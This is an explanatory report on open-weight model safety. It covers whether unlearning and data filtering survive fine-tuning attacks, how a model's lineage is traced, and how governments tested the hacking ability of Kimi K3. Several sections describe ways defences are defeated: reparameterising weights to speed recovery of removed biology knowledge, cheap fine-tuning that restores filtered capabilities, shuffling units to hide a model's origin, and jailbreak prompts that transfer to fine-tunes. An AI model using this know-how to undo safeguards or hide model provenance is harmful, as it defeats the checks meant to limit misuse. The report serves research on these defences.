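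Even rows that seem comparable can mislead. Łucki and colleagues and Li, Wang and colleagues both tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with WMDP biology questions. In the first study, training on ten harmless examples raised the score to 61.6%. In the second, the score was 34.8% after 125 steps of training on the hazardous subject itself. The teams used separately edited copies of the model, but most of the gap probably arose because the second attack was too weak to recover the knowledge left in the model. The new defence's score of 34.1% against the same attack is therefore weak evidence that it would survive a better one.

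## Can anyone guarantee that a removed capability stays gone?

No one can guarantee this, because someone with enough data and computing power can train any skill into a model, even one that never had it. Casper and colleagues conclude that defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. A guarantee can therefore only set a minimum on the effort needed to bring a capability back, such as the amount of training.

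A model that contains no information about a subject is not necessarily slow to learn it, though some had hoped it would be. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved this in October 2026 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They also argued that the *Deep Ignorance* results, the main evidence for data filtering, depend on an arbitrary choice in how the models' weights are written, but this claim is much less certain.

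### Recovery time

Recovery time is the number of training updates a stated attack needs to bring a model's error on the unwanted task down to a chosen level:

τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t updates, L is the average error on the attacker's data, and ε is the chosen level. Stating the attack means specifying which weights it changes, which training algorithm it uses, and how far each update moves the weights (the step size).

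A guarantee is a lower bound on τ that holds for every attack in a stated family. Experiments can't provide one, because an attack that succeeds after 500 updates shows only that recovery takes at most 500, and if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A guarantee requires a proof based on some property of the released model.

### Why information content is not enough

Rosati and colleagues examined mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another), which Deeb and Roger also use in their strict definition of removal. A photograph of a tossed coin gives you one bit of information about how it landed, and a photograph of the ceiling gives you none. For a language model, the relevant quantity could be how much the weights reveal about the removed training data, which perfect filtering would reduce to zero. It could also be how much the model's internal activity reveals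 about the right answers, which perfect unlearning would reduce to zero.

The simplest example is a model with a single weight, which is also its output. It trains on four harmless examples, whose right answer is 0, and one harmful example, whose right answer is +1 or −1, depending on a coin toss. The weight starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to the current example's right answer (a step size of 0.5).

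Suppose the coin toss gives +1. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5. If it comes first, the weight jumps to 0.5 and each of the four harmless examples then halves it, so it ends at 0.03125. Either way, the sign of the weight matches the coin toss, so the weight holds exactly one bit of information about the toss.

An attacker now retrains the model on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1, so each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the weight is w at release, the error after s updates is

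½ (1 − w)² × 0.9²ˢ

and the attack succeeds when this reaches 0.01.

| Position of harmful example | Weight at release | Information held | Error at release | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 12 |
| First | 0.03125 | 1 bit | 0.469 | 19 |
| Not in the data | 0 | none | 0.5 | 19 |

The first two models hold the same information, but the capability takes longer to recover in one than in the other. Leaving the harmful example out of training gives no more protection than training on it first. The number of updates needed also depends on the attacker's choices. With a step size of 0.5, the three models would need 2, 3 and 3 updates.

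Rosati and colleagues saw a similar effect of order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Recovery tended to be faster when the target material had appeared later in training.

The next step in the argument uses models that behave identically. This addresses the possible objection that a tester could tell the first two models apart by their errors at release.

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, computes the same thing with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Suppose we train both versions to have a product of 2, with a step size of 0.01. Each update changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. After one update, the first version has weights of 1.01 and 1.01 and a product of about 1.02. The second has weights of 10.001 and 0.2 and a product of about 2.00, so its training is already finished.

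Language models also contain pairs of weight matrices that are multiplied together, so one can rewrite a model in this way without changing its answers. The rewriting is reversible, so the model keeps the same information, but it may learn at a different speed. Any guarantee based only on information must set the same minimum amount of retraining for every version, so that minimum can't be higher than what the fastest version needs.

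That promise would still be useful if even the fastest version were slow. Rosati and colleagues show that it isn't always slow, using a model that outputs a × x, where x is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is x. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. One update with a step size of 1 sets a to 1, and the model is then always right. A guarantee based on information alone therefore can't rule out recovery in one update.

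This model learns quickly because its input already contains everything the task needs. Similarly, a filtered language model may know enough ordinary biology to learn the missing parts easily. An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, fits this idea. A version that had never been trained to tell two kinds of news story apart learned to do so in about 75 updates, while versions that had learned the task and then had it removed took about 252. The first version was also much worse at recognising other kinds of story, so the two are not closely matched. In a single run, rewriting one of the unlearned models cut the number of updates it needed to recover the task from 280 to 25.

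### Rewriting the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tried this on two 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models, one with the strong filter and one with no filter. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly. They trained each version for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. They did this three times, changing only the order of the training questions.

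| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to be slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to be faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The rewritten filtered model matched the original unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed model did slightly worse on new questions than the filtered model as released, even though its own training data was unfiltered. Rosati and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for how the weights are written.

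### Does this show that filtering gives little protection?

The proof doesn't show this, only that some models with no information recover quickly. Filtered language models may or may not be among them. Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what can be certified from a model's information content and does not show that filtering is useless. The stronger claim has to rest on the experiment, which has several weaknesses.

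First, they never tried to speed up the unfiltered model, though by their own reasoning the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. Even with that advantage, the filtered model finished six points behind on new questions, compared with about 15 points before the rewriting. A gap of six questions in 100 is too small to settle the matter, because the filtered model's score varied by about five points between runs.

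The attack was also short, at only 293 updates, so its results can't explain why the filtered models still lagged after O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat that longer attack on the rewritten models, which would be the obvious way to test whether filtering still has an advantage.

The two studies also used different training material. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the most guessable questions, but Rosati and colleagues drew on the full set. Training on quiz questions can teach a model how the quiz works, and the filtered model's score of 45.3% without rewriting is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer. Some of the "recovered" knowledge may therefore be test technique, which a filtered model can learn as well as an unfiltered one.

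Finally, the experiment used plain gradient descent, in which a larger slope means a proportionally larger change to a weight. Many people fine-tune with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust for the size of recent slopes and so move most weights by similar amounts. In the two-weight example, moving both weights by 0.01 would take the first version's product to 1.02 and the second's to 1.10. Rewriting would still speed up learning, but by about 5 times instead of 50. Rosati and colleagues' mathematical analysis of rewriting covers only plain gradient descent, and they say other algorithms need their own analysis.

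However, results with AdamW aren't reassuring about filtering. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the same filtered model, without any rewriting, on WMDP biology questions. At the fastest setting tried, the model's score on held-out questions rose from 41% to above 60% in about 126 steps. That was only two to six times as many steps as nine Llama models with unlearning or similar defences needed (20 to 66). This test has the same problem with quiz questions, and it didn't include the unfiltered model, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from filtering.

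I think filtering probably slows recovery, but how much depends heavily on the attack. In a University of Oxford announcement of the original study, its co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, and the paper's claims are more cautious. O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the October paper.

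### What developers can still promise

A developer can still make a claim about how well a removal holds up against a specified attack. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) do this well in *DETER*. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on data with most of the medical text removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, to push the model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else.

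They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that worked best for the attacker. At the largest size, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and a filtered model also treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 0.15 million. The model with suppression during pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At the smallest size, it needed only three times as many as with filtering alone.

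This is an improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining. It is also not a proven minimum, and an attacker who rewrote the weights first might need fewer.

A claim that a removed capability will stay gone is less useful if real attackers are likely to use the methods it excludes. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), for example, considers releases in which the developer protects a small, safety-critical part of the weights. Its claim covers low-budget fine-tuning of the remaining weights and excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part. Such a defence could prevent accidents, but a determined attacker has no reason to avoid the excluded methods.

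Rosati, Zeng and colleagues draw a similar line between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and security, where somebody is. They use rewriting as a defence, giving a model weights that produce the same answers but cause ordinary fine-tuning to break it. They prove that this can slow standard training methods, but also that an attacker who understands the method can undo it with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In its present form, the defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

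As with the *Deep Ignorance* attack, computing costs alone are unlikely to stop many people. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models without viral proteins, then restored nearly all of the lost performance by fine-tuning them on the missing material. The cost rose with model size but was only about $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

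A guarantee about the data an attacker would need may be more useful. In each of the toy examples, the attacker trained on the right answer, so the attacker must already have had it. If a model's weights contain no information about a fact, nobody can extract it from them, and further training can restore it only if the new data contains the fact or clues to it. The October proof doesn't affect this. This kind of guarantee works better for isolated facts than for skills such as hacking.

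How well this protects in practice depends on how hard the data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues say there is little understanding of how the effort put into a dataset on a dangerous subject relates to what a model learns from it.

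## How can one tell which model a derivative came from?

Users of a derivative can apply what a developer has learned about a release, such as what it can do and what the developer removed from it, only if they know which release the derivative came from. Usually the only evidence is what the uploader declares, and many uploaders declare nothing. A statistical test of the weights can show very reliably whether two models share an ancestor. It is harder to show which came first, and harder still to trace a model that one can only question through an online service. A model trained on another's answers inherits none of its weights, so weight tests generally miss this kind of derivative.

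### What uploaders declare

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in an optional field called base_model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found the field filled in for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch. But *modelDNA* (2026) cites a separate survey that found no documented parentage for more than 60% of models and had to fill gaps in the largest families by hand.

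The text of a model card sometimes identifies the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with a known parent, using cards without the base_model field. A simple program listed every model mentioned in each card. The list included the right parent in 54.3% of cases, and in those cases the parent was nearly always the first model mentioned. The program would probably do worse on models with unknown parents, because their cards are likely to be less informative.

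Popular models are poorly documented too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The model-card part of the record, which covers information such as test results and limitations, was 19.5% complete on average. Only 39% of the models had a dataset listed.

Even when an uploader names the parent model, the record may omit how the derivative was made. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that the method was missing for more than half of 317,133 language models. They trained a program to guess it from a model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the settings needed to load the model. With the guesses added, the number of chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788,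 and many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to belong to longer chains. The program only fills in the method for links already on record, so it can't find a parent that nobody declared.

Configuration files can also contain direct clues. For example, the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot still includes the name "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", presumably the model its maker started from. Uploaders may leave such a line in by accident, but they can also easily delete it.

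Merging, renaming and re-uploading models all make the record of their origins less reliable. The page for a merged model may name only some of its parents or omit the proportions. Someone who uploads a copy under a new name may not carry over the model card, the declared parent or the history of changes. Ogawa and colleagues point out that such re-uploads and careless entries can make a recorded lineage wrong even when no one intends to deceive. Comparing files would identify an exact copy, but even brief further training changes the files.

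### Why weights reveal ancestry

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that respond to different patterns in the input. The model's design doesn't determine which unit learns which pattern, and swapping two of a layer's units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. The order of the units therefore depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but creates no pressure to reorder them, so a derivative keeps its parent's order.

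Here are three invented models, each with four units and two weights per unit. B is a fine-tune of A. C comes from a different random start and happens to have learned almost the same four patterns. (Real models with separate origins don't match this neatly.)

| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.8 | −0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5, −0.7 | 0.5, −0.6 | −0.6, −0.5 |
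| 4 | −0.6, −0.4 | −0.7, −0.4 | −0.1, 0.8 |

Now pair each of A's units with the most similar unit in the other model. In B, the partners of units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are units 1, 2, 3 and 4. In C, they are units 2, 4, 1 and 3. A rank correlation measures how well the order has survived:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. For B, every d is 0 and r is 1. For C, the squared differences add up to 10, so r is 1 − 60/60, or 0.

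If A and B were unrelated, all 24 possible orders would be equally likely, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. With ten units, the chance would be one in 3.6 million.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test that combines the results from all of a model's layers. The test gives a p-value, the chance of a match at least this good between unrelated models. The p-value is exact whatever data either model saw, as long as training treated all units alike, which the usual algorithms do.

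Researchers tried the test on 21 models that shared the design of Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values, some too small for a standard number format. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

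However, the test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. If D is another fine-tune of A, then B and D match each other just as each matches A. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can also shuffle its units.

Zhu and colleagues designed another test to deal with shuffling. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The test matches the units of one model to those of another twice, once with each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. For 141 pairs of unrelated models, they agreed about as often as chance would predict. For related models, they agreed closely, even after the researchers had replaced a layer's units with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test also works on models of different sizes. It identified the layers that Meta probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to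 make Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the simpler test, it offers no mathematical guarantee for its results.

### Parents and more distant relatives

In January 2026, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, proposed a way to tell a direct parent from a more distant relative. It checks whether the change in weights between two models fits the change in what they know. Let θ_P and θ_C be the weights of the supposed parent and child, and θ₀ the weights from which the parent's own training began. The method builds a third model with weights

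θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

This third model is meant to contain the knowledge the child lost or changed. If the child came from the parent, the parent's knowledge should roughly equal the child's plus the third model's.

To test this on language models, they asked all three models 300 questions and collected five answers to each. They converted the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on known parents and children, then combined the child's list with the third model's and compared the result with the parent's. Their proof that only true descendants fit largely assumes that unrelated models don't, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

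In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the method recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. An earlier method recognised 80% and wrongly accepted 33%. Results were similar for five other families of language models.

In families of small image classifiers, the similarity score also fell with each generation. It was typically about 0.85 for a parent, 0.55 for a grandparent, 0.4 for a great-grandparent and below 0.2 for an unrelated model. For language models, the researchers had no suitable grandparents and used siblings instead, so it is less clear how well the method separates generations there.

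A false-positive rate of 2% is low for a single accusation, but a search that checks one model against 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about 20 false matches. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, worse than missing a real relationship.

### Rebuilding a whole family tree

Ogawa and colleagues' method, from November 2026, is meant to identify every parent in a family of models at once, including which model in each linked pair came from the other. It uses only the probabilities that each model gives to chosen answers, which some online services report, so it doesn't need the weights. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes that task's answers more probable, and models later derived from it tend to keep part of the gain.

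For each possible parent and child, the method works out how much more probable the child finds the answers to each task (the average difference in log probability per token). It then calculates

score = largest difference − max(second-largest difference, size of the most negative difference)

The score is high when the child is better at exactly one task and unchanged at the rest, which is what one round of fine-tuning should produce.

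Suppose that R is a pretrained model, M is R fine-tuned on maths, and T is M fine-tuned on translation. With invented numbers, the scores are:

| Possible parent → child | Maths | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → M | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| M → T | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R → T | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| T → M | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The method chooses the tree with the highest total, which here is R → M → T at 1.4. Making both M and T children of R would give 0.8.

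The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models, starting from small Llama and Qwen models. The method correctly identified 74% of parents when it used the actual fine-tuning examples. An outsider rarely has those examples, and with other examples of the same tasks, the figure fell to 55.8%. Choosing parents at random would get about 16% right, and calling every model a child of the root would get 32%. On the trees that started from the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the method got only 23% right with the other examples, worse than always guessing the root.

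These figures also depend on information that a real investigator may not have, namely which model was the root and which tasks the family's makers had used. When the method had to identify the root as well, accuracy without the original examples dropped to 47.5%.

The method also assumes that no model in the family is missing. If M's maker never published it, the method would still assign T a parent, either R or some other relative, and the result would not show that M was missing. This could happen often, since a company that trains a model in several stages may publish only the last.

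Access to the weights makes the task much easier. In the same experiments, linking the models whose weights differed least recovered every link in every tree, but didn't show which model in each pair came from the other. An older method, MoTHer, estimates that direction from the shape of the distribution of weights.

### When only the answers are available

Many services return only text. An investigator can still compare a model's answers with those of possible ancestors, but a simple comparison of two models can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than two independently trained models did.

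*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, from February 2026, therefore compares a whole pool of candidates at once. In one version, every model continues about 100,000 unfinished sentences by one token, and the distance between two models is the share of sentences on which they differ. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Find the candidate closest to the model under investigation.
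2. Shuffle the distances among the candidates many times, to see how close the closest one would be by chance.
3. If the real one is significantly closer than that, move it into the set of likely ancestors.
4. Repeat with the remaining candidates until none stands out.

If the candidates agree with the model on 70%, 55%, 40%, 40% and 40% of sentences, the procedure would probably pick the first two and then stop. It can also pick none.

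The paper proves that, as the number of prompts grows without limit,

P(the set contains every true ancestor) ≥ 1 − α

where α is an error rate that the user chooses. With α at 0.05, the chance of missing an ancestor is at most 5%. That guarantee has several limits:

- It covers missed ancestors and not false accusations. A separate result says that the set will contain only ancestors, but it requires every ancestor to be clearly closer than every other candidate.
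- It covers only models in the pool. If the true parent isn't there, the method may return nothing or a close relative.
- It applies exactly only with unlimited prompts, so the error rate for any real test is an approximation.
- The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance. A grandparent is usually further away than a parent, so strictly speaking the proof covers only the parent. If a sibling happened to be closest, the proof would count it as the ancestor.

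The method worked well in experiments on 455 models with up to about three billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases, and the sets it returned averaged 2.1 models. It also produced few false matches as the pool grew, while methods that test one pair at a time produced more. However, the true parents were taken from Hugging Face's base-model field, so any wrong entries there would have affected the results.

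### Retraining, merging, distillation and disguise

| Method | Heavy retraining | Merging | Distillation | Disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Works after 750 billion more tokens | Finds shared parts in a hybrid model | Treats the student as unrelated | Shuffling defeats the simpler test but not the other |
| Shang and colleagues | Score falls with each generation | No separate result | Found 36% to 76% of students, in image classifiers | Weaker after heavy pruning or training on the test questions |
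| Ogawa and colleagues | Tried on at most three rounds of fine-tuning | Excluded | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Provable Model Provenance Set* | Signal fades with each generation | No separate result | No separate result | Not among its main tests |

Someone who has the candid
ates' weights may still be able to identify a merged model's parents. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.6 in the other and 0.3 in the merged model, a weighted average would have used 75% of the first parent and 25% of the second. *modelDNA* finds the proportions that best fit a sample of many weights, and checks the results against merges whose recipes are public.

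Distillation is the biggest gap in weight tests. A student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers has none of its weights, so a weight test will correctly show no relation between the two, but the student may still have acquired the teacher's skills. For DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, a weight test would identify Qwen or Llama as the parent but would not detect R1's role. Shang and colleagues addressed this problem for image classifiers by distilling the suspect into a new model with the parent's architecture, then testing that model. They detected 76% of students that had kept much of the original's accuracy, but only 36% of the least accurate ones.

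Researchers keep finding new ways to disguise a model's origin and new tests that withstand them. Zhu and colleagues describe ways of rewriting a model that evade an earlier weight test without changing the model's answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a newer test that withstood rewriting of this kind and still recognised pruned and quantised descendants, though it doesn't show the direction of descent either. Researchers have tried each test only against the disguises they thought of. Some disguises also damage the model. For example, deleting half of a language model's weights weakened Shang and colleagues' method but made the model much worse at writing.

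### What the parent doesn't tell you

An investigator who knows the parent model knows which inherited flaws to look for. Ogawa and colleagues cite work in which hostile prompts developed on a pretrained model succeeded more often against its fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models did. Faults can pass from a parent model to its derivatives, but not the other way.

A test that confirms a derivative's parent is much weaker evidence of what the derivative can do, because further training can change its abilities a great deal. Two derivatives of the same parent can be very different, and the test doesn't show what each maker trained them on. Casper and colleagues note that long chains of modification also make it harder to work out who is responsible for harm.

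For example, Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Kimi K3, but K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks in the company's hacking test. Someone who used K3's score to judge K3.1 Pro would have underestimated it.

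## How are capabilities tracked from parent to derivative, and who must test again?

Usually nobody has to test a derivative again. Researchers can predict a derivative's general scores from those of its relatives, but the predictions are rough and probably a poor guide to rare dangerous skills. Government institutes focus on the most capable releases, not the thousands of models that other people build from them. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties only in exceptional cases. The usual criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

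### Predicting a score from a model's relatives

Popular model families gain derivatives too quickly for anyone to test each one. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), Tamura, Yano and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC tried to predict a model's scores from its family. They used results from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, covering 2,934 models and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. They identified each model's parents from its Hugging Face labels and, for some merged models, from the file that records the merge.

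Their simpler method averages the results of a model's close relatives:

predicted chance of a correct answer = relatives that answered correctly / all close relatives

If someone merges three models, two of which answer a question correctly, the predicted chance for the merged model is 2/3.

The main method adapts matrix factorisation, a technique that recommendation systems use to guess which products a customer will like. It gives each model u a short list of numbers, m_u, and each question i another list, x_i. The predicted chance that the model answers correctly is

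σ(m_u · x_i)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With m = (1.2, −0.5) and x = (1.0, 0.4), the total is 1.0 and the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts all the lists until the predictions fit the known results as well as possible.

Tamura and colleagues added a penalty that keeps related models close together:

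(λ/2) Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

Here A_uv is 1 if one of the two models derives directly from the other and 0 if not, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum counts each pair twice, which is why there is a 2 underneath. Suppose that a parent's list is (1.2, −0.5) and its derivative's is (0.9, −0.1). The pair then adds 0.25λ to the total that training tries to minimise, so the derivative will move that far from its parent only if its own results justify it. A derivative with no results yet simply ends up near its relatives. (A similar penalty links questions with similar wording.)

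In one experiment, the researchers trained a score predictor on 105 models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B and tested it on 18 others. In another, they trained it on 2,534 models of all kinds and tested it on 200. For comparison, they used a neural network that was given each model's size, architecture and type but not its parents. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

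| Method | Qwen family | All families |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation with the family penalty | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Averaging over relatives | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Neural network without parentage | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Knowing a model's family clearly helps when the models are diverse. The paper reports that its main method improves correlation by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over ordinary matrix factorisation on certain tasks. Most of the gaps in the table are larger because they are measured against the network, which is a different and weaker baseline.

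Still, a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation between models. The higher figure for the Qwen family comes from just 18 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.9. Accuracy on individual questions also barely changed as the strength of the penalty, λ, went from a billionth to a thousandth. Tamura and colleagues take this as a sign that family information is a stable guide, but it could also mean that the penalty contributes less than it seems to.

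Some abilities stayed closer to the parent's than others. Within the Qwen family, averaging over relatives gave a correlation of 0.61 on a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.43 on graduate-level science, but only 0.18 on following instructions. This is probably because fine-tuning more often aims to change how a model follows instructions than to add specialised knowledge. It fits the earlier evidence that light fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities.

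Tamura and colleagues also asked how many test results the method needs. In their detailed results for the Qwen family, it needed 50 to 100 questions per model to match what other methods achieved with 500 or more. This is more modest than the claim in their introduction that ten questions per model are enough to come close to the best correlations. It would still save a developer a lot of computing when choosing which of several merges to pursue.

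### Why ordinary scores may miss a dangerous skill

None of the six benchmarks tests hacking or knowledge useful for weapons. The same method could in principle predict those skills, but only if somebody had already tested many of a model's relatives for them.

Rare exceptions are a harder problem. If a model's relatives all fail a difficult hacking task, the prediction from their average is zero, even if the new derivative's maker has spent months training it to hack. The prediction is then wrong for the model that matters most. A high correlation across 200 ordinary models wouldn't reveal this error, because one dangerous exception hardly changes the correlation.

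General scores are not a reliable substitute either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by it and by two OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
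| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of GPT-5 on general knowledge but more than 33 points lower on Cybench, a hacking test. It scored well above gpt-oss on science but below it on Cybench, and the two models rank in the opposite order on the other hacking test. An estimate of Kimi K2 Thinking's hacking ability based on its general scores would have been too high, and a similar estimate for another model could be too low.

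I think family predictions are best used to decide what to test. A tester who can examine only 20 derivatives might start with those whose general scores differ most from the scores predicted from their relatives, since their training probably changed them a lot.

### How two governments tested Kimi K3

Governments mostly track open-weight families by testing each major release. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after Moonshot had put the model online but before it published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with leading closed American models and with GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at the time.

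One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to making the browser run code of the attacker's choice. The other, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

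| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

(The closed models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.)

Kimi K3 finished the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in. With only one success in ten attempts, its true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. TechInformed points out that the later steps of the attack need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean the model had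 done half the work.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the network's builders had deliberately left a path through it.

The test may have understated Kimi K3's ability for other reasons too. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also report no tests of a version fine-tuned for hacking. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks as released, so refusals did not hold it back. For the American models, the institutes had to switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

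### Did distillation leave a gap?

Kimi K3's hacking results were surprisingly weak given how well it had done on general tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable, a closed Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little on attacks. A model trained on them would learn much less about hacking than about programming.

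If this is right, a developer's safeguards limit what other companies' models can learn from its own, even though no weights pass between them.

However, the evidence is thin. The tests show only that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, which could also be because Moonshot gave it little practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly after more post-training, even with security data removed, which suggests that lack of practice was at least part of the reason. Kimi K2 Thinking had a similar imbalance eight months earlier, which could reflect earlier distillation or just the company's priorities.

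### How far behind are open-weight models?

Testers estimate how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the earlier closed model with the most similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to two Chinese models in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months.

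The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even at release. V4-Pro's lag there must therefore have been longer than the headline range. A full run on the network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's listed prices, compared with roughly $85 for either Opus model.

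Other estimates cover general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave one in December 2025, based on other organisations' data. The research group Epoch AI published another in May 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gave one in December. Epoch AI also has an index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index.

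| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
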